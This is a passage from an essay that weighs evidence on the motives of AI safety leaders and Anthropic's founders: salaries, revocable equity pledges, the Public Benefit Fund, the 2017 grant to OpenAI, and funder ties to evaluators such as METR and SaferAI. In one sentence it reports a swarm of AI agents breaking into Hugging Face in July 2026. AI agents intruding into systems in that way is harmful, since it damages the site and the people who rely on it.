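No leader owned the house, so none could profit from selling it, and the purchase is weak evidence of greed. It raises a better question about impartial judgement, because the people who concluded that a manor house was a good use of charitable money would also enjoy working in one. An outsider cannot tell from this whether they made a sound decision about a venue or fell into motivated reasoning. The financial part of the defence can be checked by comparing the cost of the venture with what the same events would have cost in hotels. The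 venture's cost was the purchase price minus the sale price, plus upkeep and the return the money could have earned elsewhere.

### What they could earn elsewhere

Nonprofit salaries are small compared with pay at AI companies. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back shares from current and former staff with at least two years at the company, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Each could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million. Anyone who reached that limit therefore held at least $10 million in shares, and the $2 million was more than four years of Hassenfeld's pay and benefits. Anthropic was then worth $61.5 billion. It listed in November 2026 at about $1.5 trillion, some 24 times as much, though the value of each share rose by less because the company had issued new ones in between.

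This comparison suits some leaders better than others. Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, so a job at an AI company was a realistic alternative for her. Hassenfeld left a career in finance, and a philosophy lecturer may have given up very little. The estimate should also use the odds at the time. A researcher who turned down Anthropic shares in 2021 gave up a chance at wealth, and the shares' later value overstates what that chance was worth.

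Hendrycks has given up pay more directly. He also advises Musk's company xAI on safety, for a symbolic salary of $1 and no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025). Shares in an AI company could have been worth a great deal, so this is evidence that he isn't in the role for money. It is weaker evidence about whether he wants status or influence, because he keeps the title and the access, and refusing the shares makes his advice more credible.

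### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* takes their holdings from the amended S-1, the prospectus that a US company must file before it sells shares to the public. On 30 September, each founder had between 241.4 million shares (Daniela Amodei) and 245.3 million (Dario Amodei). The other five are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

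The seven holdings total 1.70 billion shares, worth about $141 billion at the listing price of $83. The promised 80% comes to $113 billion, close to the $112 billion reported by the Associated Press in a story carried by WFTV. The small difference may arise because the share counts include some stock options and, for Dario Amodei, shares that he can vote but may not own. On average, each founder had about $20 billion, of which $16 billion is promised, leaving $4 billion.

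These sums change quickly. In February, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledge at about $5.4 billion per founder. By the listing, both the pledge and the part each founder would keep had tripled. The shares had risen to $91.88 by 27 November, adding roughly $430 million to each founder's unpledged fifth in just over a week.

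Nobody can force the founders to keep their pledge, which Anthropic's filing describes as voluntary and revocable, with no timetable, according to Infobae (2026). The pledge's size is also slightly uncertain, because Transformer reports it as 80% of the founders' *wealth* and the Associated Press as 80% of their *equity*. The two amounts are nearly the same while the founders' money is in Anthropic shares, but they would differ if a founder sold shares and made a second fortune with the proceeds.

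The filing also allows the founders to give through private foundations or donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, from which the donor recommends grants to other charities. Money can therefore leave a founder's hands long before it helps anybody, and how much the founder has given up depends on how far it has travelled:

| Where the money is | Can the leader take it back? | Can the leader still direct it? |
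|---|---|---|
| Pledged, but still in the leader's own name | Yes | Yes |
| In the leader's private foundation | No | Yes |
| In a donor-advised fund | No | Largely, by recommending grants |
| With an independent charity | No | Only through conditions on the gift |

Money promised in a revocable pledge stays in the first row. The founders could have moved at least some shares to a lower row before the listing, as Moskovitz and Tuna did when they transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit. They may have good reasons to wait, such as taxes or not yet knowing where to give, but waiting also keeps their options open.

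Some evidence about the founders dates from before they were rich. Dario Amodei signed Giving What We Can's 10% pledge in 2010, while he was still a student, and he described for GiveWell a $10,000 donation to VillageReach, which improves access to vaccines. Infobae reports that Brown and Clark have also signed the pledge. In 2010 Amodei had no AI wealth to justify and few people to impress, and $10,000 is a lot for a student. That gift is arguably better evidence of altruism than a revocable promise of $16 billion, although it shows his motives sixteen years ago, and they may have changed. Kaplan's story that he and Amodei discussed charity in a shared car as doctoral students deserves less weight, because he told it in 2025 and telling it required no sacrifice.

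### Employee matching and the Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's staff can also pledge shares, which the company matches. It adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees and one for each given by newer staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company may add $53 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’* reports that about half the staff take part.

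Matching lets employees direct more money to charity at the same cost to themselves. If an employee on the 3:1 rate gives 1,000 shares at $83, charities receive 4,000 shares, worth $332,000, and the employee gives up $83,000, or less after tax relief. In the formula from the previous section, the good done (G) is four times as large for the same personal cost (L). An employee would therefore give even if they cared only a quarter as much about the beneficiaries as an unmatched donor would have to. This is probably why the scheme does a lot of good, but it also makes a matched gift weaker evidence of selflessness than the amount the charity receives suggests.

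Pledging may also bring employees some power. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as giving staff other than the founders special votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Outsiders should count this as a benefit of pledging, although few donors would pledge millions for a small say in how their employer is run.

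The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is separate from the founders' and employees' pledges. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into the fund, nearly 850 million shares worth about $80 billion at $95 each. UA.News reports that the fund gains another 2 percentage points each time Anthropic's value rises by more than 50% from the listing price, with the first step at $124.50 a share. The fund's first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. It may later give to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, but Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political donations.

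The fund is a limited-liability company inside Anthropic, which leaves Anthropic freer than a charitable foundation would. US law requires a private foundation to pay out at least 5% of its assets a year and to disclose a good deal about itself. A limited-liability company has no such payout rule and discloses less, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. But it brings no tax deduction until the shares reach a public charity, so Anthropic did not choose this form for an immediate tax break. Brian Mittendorf, who holds a chair in accounting at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the announcement was more an intention to do things later than "an act now". Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, accused Anthropic of currying public favour while keeping control.

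The fund is weak evidence of the founders' generosity, because they own only about a tenth of the company and other shareholders bear most of the cost. It is better evidence of what they want the company to be, since a founder who cared only about the share price would probably not have proposed it unless they thought the goodwill was worth 5% of the company. OpenAI's philanthropy is also weak evidence of its executives' generosity. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has committed $1 billion to grants, but that money belongs to the nonprofit and costs the executives nothing directly. Musk has pledged to donate some of his SpaceX shares, which would reduce his own wealth if he does it.

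Anthropic also says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. On the figures above, the fund, the matching shares and the employees' own pledges come to a little under 10% of the company, and the founders' pledges add another 8%. So the 20% seems to include the founders' pledges, and nearly half of it could disappear if the founders changed their minds.

### How well people keep such promises

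The best-known precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started in 2010. Nearly 260 very rich people have since promised to give away at least half of their wealth. After 15 years, the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, found that the combined wealth of the original US members had grown by 283% and that much of their giving had gone into private foundations (Observer, 2025).

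The first figure shows that donors rarely give large sums fast enough to shrink a growing fortune. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, made a similar point to the Associated Press about technology executives, few of whom have "actually managed to empty the safe". The figure doesn't prove that the pledgers were insincere, though critics often read it that way. The broad US stock market rose by more than 283% over the same period, so someone could have given away a substantial part of a fortune and still ended up much richer. Pledgers also have until the end of their lives to give.

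Giving What We Can asks for less money, but sooner. In 2009, 23 people in Oxford signed its pledge to give a tenth of their income for the rest of their working lives. Infobae now puts the total at almost 11,500. More than 60 of them are current or former Anthropic employees, according to a Financial Times count cited in Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

This pledge isn't legally binding either. Members don't have to report their donations to the organisation, so those who stop reporting may still be giving. The share of members who record a full tenth is therefore best treated as a minimum for the share who keep the pledge. A signature alone is weak evidence. Bankman-Fried was signatory number 1,888, and Giving What We Can removed his name from its public list after his conviction.

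Keeping the pledge would still be unusual, even among effective altruists. Surveys of the movement by the research group Rethink Priorities have found that the typical respondent gives well under a tenth of their income, partly because many respondents are students or have just started work.

Ord and MacAskill went further when they launched the pledge. Ord promised to live on about £18,000 a year, adjusted for inflation, and give away the rest of his earnings. MacAskill made a similar commitment and was living on about £26,000 in 2022. Outsiders mostly have to take their word for this, though they would find it hard to hide a luxurious life from friends and colleagues for over a decade.

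Pledging a percentage of income reduces the financial incentive to earn more, while an income cap removes it for anything earned above the cap. Someone who gives 10% keeps 90p of every extra pound, and someone who gives 80% keeps 20p, but someone who has reached a cap keeps nothing. If MacAskill keeps to his cap, he gains no spending money from publishing a bestseller or accepting a better-paid post, and the M in the formula is close to zero for nearly every professional choice he makes. This is about the strongest evidence against greed one could expect, but the cap doesn't limit status, and MacAskill has gained plenty of it.

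### Does giving away 80% show selflessness?

The case for the Anthropic founders is that they promised to give away a larger share of their wealth than the Giving Pledge asks for, and did so before the company's listing, when they could have kept everything or waited until they retired. Transformer notes that billionaires rarely turned to charity until long after their companies went public. Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg were exceptions, starting to give around the time of Facebook's listing. If the Anthropic founders keep their promise, the gift will be among the largest in history.

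A founder who gives away $16 billion of a $20 billion fortune still has $4 billion and loses nothing noticeable in daily life. A family whose savings fall from $100,000 to $20,000 loses the same percentage, but may lose its chance of a home. Economists often assume that losing a given percentage of one's wealth hurts equally at every level, but hardly anybody would believe that the founder suffers as much as the family. Ord, on an academic salary, gave up more comfort than the founder would.

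This reply weakens the evidence but doesn't eliminate it. Many billionaires could give away 80% of their wealth without noticing, and most of them don't, so the money must be worth something to them, perhaps as power or as a measure of success. A founder who gives it up anyway differs from them in some way. But the seven founders made the promise together, and anyone who refused would have been conspicuous, so the joint pledge is weaker evidence about each of them than seven separate decisions would be.

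The other reply is that choosing where billions go is a form of power. Dagens PS describes the worry that philanthropy gives a few very rich people disproportionate influence over which problems society works on. The founders also wouldn't lose control of the company by giving away all their stock, as most company founders would. They hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters through an entity called Founder LLC, and UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that this share doesn't depend on how much of the company they own.

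How much power a donor keeps depends on where the money goes. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households with no conditions, which gives the donor almost no power over anyone. A grant to a think tank that works on AI policy could increase the donor's influence, and one that pleases a government could help the donor's company. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has said that at least one Anthropic co-founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for children. Such a gift may well help children, but it would also please an administration that has spent the autumn attacking the company, so it would be weak evidence of the donor's motive.

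Even a sincere pledge leaves a conflict of interest. If Anthropic's shares rise by 10%, each founder gains about $2 billion, of which $400 million is unpledged. The other $1.6 billion is also an incentive for a founder who cares about the causes it would fund, because faster growth would pay for more vaccines or safety research. A founder who had pledged 100% would still have a reason to look for arguments against slowing down, and might find them more persuasive because the motive was unselfish.

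The evidence should improve soon. WFTV reports that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring, so a lack of large gifts before then means little. After that, outsiders can check how much has moved down the table above and who has received it. Transformer quotes a commenter on an EA forum who predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". If a founder made large, unconditional gifts to independent groups that want Anthropic to slow down, that would be evidence against the prediction.

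## Who funds whom, and who is related to whom

A leader's own salary and shares can look modest while a spouse, housemate or main donor stands to gain or lose a fortune from the leader's decisions. Readers can look for such ties by first identifying the organisation's funders, the share of its budget each provides, and what they have invested in. They can then check for family, housing and job ties between the people who give the money and the people who receive it. For each tie, they should be able to record who disclosed it, when, and who made the decision despite it.

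Form 990 is less useful for identifying donors than for checking salaries, because charities can remove donors' names from the public copy. Starting with the funder is easier. Private foundations list their grants on a different return, Form 990-PF, and some funders also publish a grants database. Dividing a funder's grants to an organisation by that organisation's revenue over several years gives a rough measure of how much it depends on the funder. A single year can mislead, because a nonprofit often records all of a three-year grant as revenue in the year the funder promises it.

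### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it had recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the research the grant would fund.

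The announcement ended by disclosing the personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Both men were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy.

Their role as advisers matters at least as much as the engagement. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best fitted its criteria, largely because of its technical advisers' views. It also discussed the grant with its technical advisers before recommending it. The announcement doesn't name the advisers it consulted, but at least two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers worked for OpenAI, the organisation asking for money. OpenAI staff also reviewed the announcement before publication.

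The announcement also doesn't name whoever approved the grant or mention anyone recusing themselves. The partnership put Karnofsky on the board, so he could hardly have stayed out of it. Open Philanthropy counted the existing "informal relationships" between the two staffs as an advantage because they would make communication easier.

Open Philanthropy gave reasons for the grant that did not depend on friendship. It argued that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. That forecast has held up well. It also noted that OpenAI had other large sources of money, so the grant would not make OpenAI too dependent on one donor. OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares, so nobody in 2017 could have foreseen a way for either housemate to get rich from the grant. Amodei and Christiano did gain a better-funded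 employer with a friend on its board. Daniela Amodei later joined OpenAI, and she and her brother both became vice-presidents there before they left to found Anthropic.

People who worry about AI risk still disagree about whether the grant did good, as Campos and Schiff describe in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Critics say the money helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up a dangerous technology. Defenders, including Dustin Moskovitz, reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere or a little earlier, so the grant barely affected the pace of AI but may have bought some say over safety. If the defenders are right, nearly all of the grant's value lay in what Karnofsky could achieve on the board, which is very hard for an outsider to measure.

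The grant is almost no evidence either way about motives, because someone who sincerely believed the published argument would have recommended it, and so would someone who wanted to help his fiancée's brother. One person could easily have had both motives without noticing. Publishing the ties counts a little in Open Philanthropy's favour, because an organisation trying to hide favouritism would have left them out. An assessment by somebody with no connection to the house would be much better evidence. Open Philanthropy planned an in-depth review at the end of the three years, and an outsider should ask who carried it out and what they concluded.

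### Why the public disclosures stopped

Five months later, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such ties and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important to the case for a grant.

Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives two reasons for publicly disclosing less about relationships between staff and grantees. The organisation had changed its mind about which information was important to share, and it thought some disclosures invaded the privacy of staff and grantees for no good purpose. Staff still had to disclose relevant relationships internally so that whoever approved a grant could consider them. Open Philanthropy also defended funding people its staff knew, arguing that its grant investigators had strong connections in their fields and that ruling out everyone they knew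 would have meant missing some of its best opportunities.

Critics within EA replied that a grant like the one to OpenAI could now go ahead without the public learning of the ties behind it. They also objected that staff with a conflict were not automatically required to withdraw, as they are at some other foundations. The privacy argument has some force for a junior researcher who once dated a grant-maker and has done nothing to deserve publicity, but it is much weaker for the head of a large funder. Internal disclosure works only if the people who receive it are independent, and in 2017 the person with the closest ties ran the organisation.

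A funder could disclose a conflict of interest and still protect privacy. It could publish that the grant investigator had a close personal tie to the grantee and that a named colleague with no such tie made the decision, without saying whether the tie was a marriage or a shared flat.

The rules are now more detailed. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relevant family members, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, such as telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the investigator from the grant. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list and must disclose gifts worth more than $50. A board seat was central to the OpenAI grant, and the policy discourages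 staff from joining grantees' boards but allows exceptions.

These rules cover people who work for Coefficient. The public summary has no rule for investments that Coefficient's donors own, and those investments have since become the larger conflict of interest.

### What research shows about sponsors and disclosure

Researchers have studied how funders affect results more thoroughly in medicine than in any other field. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review of 75 papers, compares studies sponsored by drug and device makers with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. So if half of independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would.

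The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. The bias must therefore come from somewhere else. A company can make every measurement honestly and still test its drug against a weak rival, test it at a dose that favours it, or choose which results to publish.

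Unlike a drug company, a foundation that funds AI evaluators sells nothing and may want bad news, so the 27% figure doesn't apply to AI safety. But bias might still arise in the same way, because a funder can influence which tests an evaluator runs without changing any results.

Disclosure is the usual remedy, but experiments suggest it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in a jar they had seen only briefly, with advice from other volunteers who had looked at it closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know this, and about $24 if the guesser did.

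Guessers who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but too little to make up for the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were less accurate than those of guessers who didn't know of it. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt free to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, or exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

Later studies help explain when disclosure fails. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who heard about an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. Readers may also ignore disclosures. In a randomised trial of 1,480 manuscripts at a medical journal (John and colleagues, 2019), reviewers who saw the authors' conflicts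 of interest rated the papers much the same as reviewers who didn't.

*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) is more favourable to disclosure. When advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, they were more likely to turn it down if they would have to disclose it. This counts against Open Philanthropy's decision in August 2017. Publishing a tie may do little to help readers correct for it, but an organisation that expects to publish the tie has a reason to send a different investigator.

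All of this evidence comes from settings unlike a large foundation. The coin-jar advisers were strangers who would never meet the guessers again, while a funder has a reputation to lose and critics who read its grant pages for years. Still, the experiments show that a leader doesn't resolve a conflict of interest just by disclosing it.

### The ties in 2026

Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei are now married. He has written that through her he has a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2023, when he was moving from grant-making to work on AI safety standards, someone publicly asked him how he would handle the conflict of interest. He replied that he often opened meetings by mentioning it, that he might limit himself to advising, without formal power, and that he might conclude he couldn't work in the area.

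Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, reported the hire a month later. The company hadn't announced it, though Karnofsky had updated his LinkedIn profile. He reported to co-founder Jared Kaplan and worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for managing the risks of its models. According to Transformer, he later led the development of the version Anthropic published in February 2026.

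Karnofsky had thought he might need to avoid the subject, but he later wrote safety rules for his wife's company, Anthropic. As an employee, he doesn't present himself as neutral, so readers can allow for his interest more easily than they could for an outside adviser's. His hiring is a reason to doubt that the policy is impartial. It is a weaker reason to doubt that he cares about AI risk, because he was funding work on it long before Anthropic existed.

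Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", in Tuna's words. Neither they nor their foundation owns any part of OpenAI.

They did this before Anthropic's value soared, and they can't take the shares back for themselves, so this is much better evidence against greed than a revocable pledge, even though Moskovitz still had a personal fortune of about $11 billion. But it removed only the personal part of their conflict of interest. As with the founders' pledge, a rise in Anthropic's shares still gives the couple more to give away. Tuna also chairs Coefficient Giving, which recommends almost all of their grants, including grants to groups that scrutinise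 AI companies.

Jaan Tallinn is also both an investor in Anthropic and a major donor to AI safety groups. *Neuron Makers* reports that he led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, in which Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also invested. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter essay, identifies him as the main funder of SaferAI, a safety group that scores AI companies on how well they manage risk. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and gives input on its ratings method. Siméon Campos, whose account of the OpenAI grant appears above, founded SaferAI.

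| Tie | How it became public | Decision it could bend | What anyone did about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to Daniela Amodei | Open Philanthropy's grant page, March 2017 | The $30 million grant to OpenAI | Published the tie |
| Karnofsky has a financial interest in OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife | His own writing, by 2023 | His advice on AI safety standards | Told people at meetings |
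| Karnofsky works for Anthropic | Press report, February 2025 | Anthropic's safety policy | Nothing beyond confirming the job |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation owns Anthropic shares | The couple's statements to the press | Grants to groups that assess AI companies | Gave up personal ownership |
| Tallinn invested in Anthropic and funds SaferAI | News of the 2021 funding round | SaferAI's ratings | SaferAI publishes its method but, according to the essay, no conflict-of-interest policy |

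### Anthropic's distance from effective altruism

Dario and Daniela Amodei both reject the EA label. Daniela told *Wired* that she was no expert on the movement and thought the term was a bit outdated. Critics find such remarks evasive, which is understandable given the record.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the Giving What We Can pledge, as did Amanda Askell, a prominent employee who used to be married to William MacAskill. According to Transformer, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann published a blog post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and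 Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

This record shows that Anthropic has close ties to the movement, but not that the Amodeis lied. A person can marry an effective altruist, give away a tenth of their income and still dislike the label or disagree with the movement's ideas. "I am not an effective altruist" is a claim about identity, which outsiders can't check, whereas a statement that Anthropic had no significant links to EA would be false. Daniela Amodei's statement that she is no expert on EA is hard to take at face value because she is married to Karnofsky, though she may have meant only that she isn't a spokesperson.

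The Amodeis also had an obvious incentive to distance themselves from effective altruism after Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud made the label embarrassing. Sincere and insincere people would both have done so, which makes it weak evidence about their motives. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, had the same incentive but was more candid. In an interview with Smith (*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, 2026), he said that the label carried a lot of baggage, but that he still believed in the goal and that Coefficient funds much of the movement's infrastructure.

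### How much of the field depends on Coefficient Giving

By 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had given $330 million to reduce extreme risks from AI, and Campos and Schiff call it the field's main grant-maker. The Chronicle of Philanthropy later put the total at more than $580 million. Smith reports that Coefficient is on track to give away about $2 billion across all its causes in 2026.

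Nobody has a reliable figure for Coefficient's share of all AI safety funding. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts it at 30% to 40%, based on $336 million of grants, but that total is well below the Chronicle's. The essay also later gives $336 million as Coefficient's total giving to all causes since 2011, which is actually about $7 billion. The percentage may still be roughly right, but it needs a better source. Coefficient has conceded that it provides "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money, and has urged other funders to correct its blind spots.

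Dependence on a funder is easier to measure for a single organisation. Redwood Research studies how to stop AI models from subverting human control. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists three grants to Redwood between 2021 and 2023, of roughly $9.4 million, $10.7 million and $5.3 million, for a total of about $25 million. Coefficient added $36 million in November 2025. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood's 2024 tax return shows spending of $2.9 million, so the latest grant alone would cover about 12 years at that rate. Berger told Smith that AI safety infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy.

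The same return shows revenue of $22,060 in 2024, down from $10 million the year before. The essay treats the drop as a sign that the funding is fragile, but it may only reflect how nonprofits record multi-year grants, since 2024 fell between two large ones. Either way, one funder's decision accounts for the difference in revenue between the two years.

The Center for AI Safety depended less on one source. The essay reports that nearly half of its operating revenue in 2022 and 2023 came from Open Philanthropy. GiveWell deliberately limits its dependence by capping funding from Coefficient and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, at 20% of its operating expenses (GiveWell, 2017). Offending a donor is probably a manageable risk for a group that would lose a fifth of its budget, but a group that would lose half would have to consider redundancies.

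### Does METR depend on Anthropic's shares?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an independent check on Anthropic. In response, the Substack writer Bass (2026) alleged that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation. His post drew nearly 5 million views. He argued that METR's funders depend on Good Ventures, which depends on Anthropic's share price, so harming Anthropic would threaten METR's own funding. He added that the same money pays for journalism about AI doom, and that this journalism increases demand for evaluators.

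The allegation has three links, and an outsider can test each one separately.

First, Good Ventures owns a lot of Anthropic stock. Moskovitz has confirmed that his shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. Bass values them at more than $7.7 billion and calls them the majority of the foundation's portfolio. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* traces the number to Forbes, which estimated that the couple had donated up to 0.8% of Anthropic. At the company's May valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% is worth $7.7 billion, so Bass's figure is the maximum under that estimate.

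Forbes had estimated the stake at $500 million in November 2025, when Anthropic's latest funding round had valued the company at $183 billion. That would be about 0.27% of Anthropic, worth $2.6 billion in May if the stake wasn't diluted. Good Ventures had about $10 billion in assets, so even at its ceiling the stake was a little under half of the portfolio in May, if the other holdings kept their value. After November's listing at about $1.5 trillion, the ceiling would rise to $12 billion, which could be more than half of the portfolio. Bass overstated what was known, but his main point about this link is sound.

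The second is that Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures. Berger replied, correctly, that the shares had not gone to Coefficient. But Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and relies on Coefficient for advice on its grants. A fall in Anthropic's shares would therefore leave less money for the grants Coefficient recommends, whichever entity owns the shares.

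The third link, that METR relies on this money, is the weakest. METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR has since deliberately sought other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts. METR also announced $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026, more than eight times what it spent in 2024. If most of that comes from donors with no stake in Anthropic, the allegation largely fails. A list of METR's donors and the amount from each would show whether it does.

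METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. The policy wouldn't by itself exclude a foundation that owns shares in an AI company, but METR could extend it to do so.

Anthropic doesn't pay METR, so it is wrong to say that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". But AI companies do give METR free use of their models for testing, and METR needs their permission to examine unreleased ones. It could lose that access by publishing a harsh report, even if all its donors were independent. Because METR's work consists of looking inside AI companies, keeping that access may well be a stronger incentive than money.

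Part of Bass's charge about journalism is right. Coefficient has given $3.7 million directly to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell says donors have no control over what it publishes. It also publishes Transformer, which discloses the Coefficient funding in its reporting on Anthropic's wealth and still quotes people who accuse Coefficient of serving Anthropic's interests.

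### Whether dependence changes what evaluators find

The defence of these arrangements is that few people understand advanced AI well enough to test it, and most of them have worked together, shared houses or married one another. A funder that avoided them all would have to hire people who knew less. Specialists in rare diseases have similarly close ties, and people don't generally take those as proof of corruption.

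Defenders can also point out that groups with ties to Anthropic have criticised it. SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 and then, with a change of scale, to the equivalent of 1.7. (*Who Funds the Watchdogs* counts three downgrades, but these scores show only two.) According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2026 but agreed that the risk was low.

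These criticisms show that investors' money did not buy the evaluators' silence, but they are weaker evidence that the evaluators are fully independent. SaferAI still ranked Anthropic first among the companies it rated, and METR still endorsed the conclusion that mattered most to the company. Both verdicts may be correct. But a slightly biased evaluator could also criticise the details and approve the whole, so an outsider should compare how the same evaluator treats similar conduct at different companies. If SaferAI took off as many points when OpenAI weakened a promise as when Anthropic did, Tallinn's investment probably had no effect on its ratings.

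Funding ties to Anthropic could also bias assessments against OpenAI. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Redwood's biggest known funder, Coefficient, gets most of its money from Moskovitz and his wife, whose foundation owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". OpenAI itself chose Redwood, and nothing suggests that the funding affected Redwood's work. But someone who distrusts METR's reports on Anthropic because of Moskovitz's shares should be just as wary of harsh findings by Redwood about OpenAI.

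The more serious worry is that nobody gets money to ask certain questions. Campos and Schiff write that Open Philanthropy's large and steady funding let it express "its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels", from training young researchers to creating new organisations. It preferred to work closely with AI companies and steer them. People who thought the companies should stop had less money to spend. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety project whose request for $1 million Coefficient rejected, wrote that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them".

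Disappointed applicants are poor judges of why they were rejected, and Coefficient may think that protests don't work. Its preference for cooperating with companies also goes back at least to the OpenAI grant of 2017, four years before Moskovitz could have bought a share of Anthropic, so the shares can't have caused that preference. They could still make it harder for Coefficient to change course. If the evidence began to favour a long pause in AI development, Coefficient's advisers would have to recommend funding a campaign whose success might wipe out a good part of their main donor's endowment.

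Anthropic's founders and employees may soon become major donors to the same groups, which would make the problem worse. Karnofsky has acknowledged that staff could be a big source of money for the nonprofits that might review Anthropic, yet Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. A group is freer with a grant paid up front for several years than with one it must win again every year. Redwood's grant may be of the first kind, depending on its terms. Even then, the group's independence will be tested if it publishes something its funder dislikes and then applies for renewal.

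## Status, glory and the wish to be the saviour

A leader who owns no shares, takes a modest salary and has no conflict of interest involving a funder can still gain a lot of status from the work.

*A Non-Cynical Reading of AI Risk Letters*, a 2023 essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that prominent people who warn about AI believe what they say, but that their real aim is a place in history, either as the creators of a godlike machine or as the prophets who warned of it. It treats money, fame and influence as by-products. The essay names nobody and concedes that most people who sign letters about AI risk hold milder views. Outsiders can't check the deepest motives of unnamed people, but they can check which rewards are on offer and whether a particular leader acts like someone pursuing them.

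### Rewards that no tax return shows

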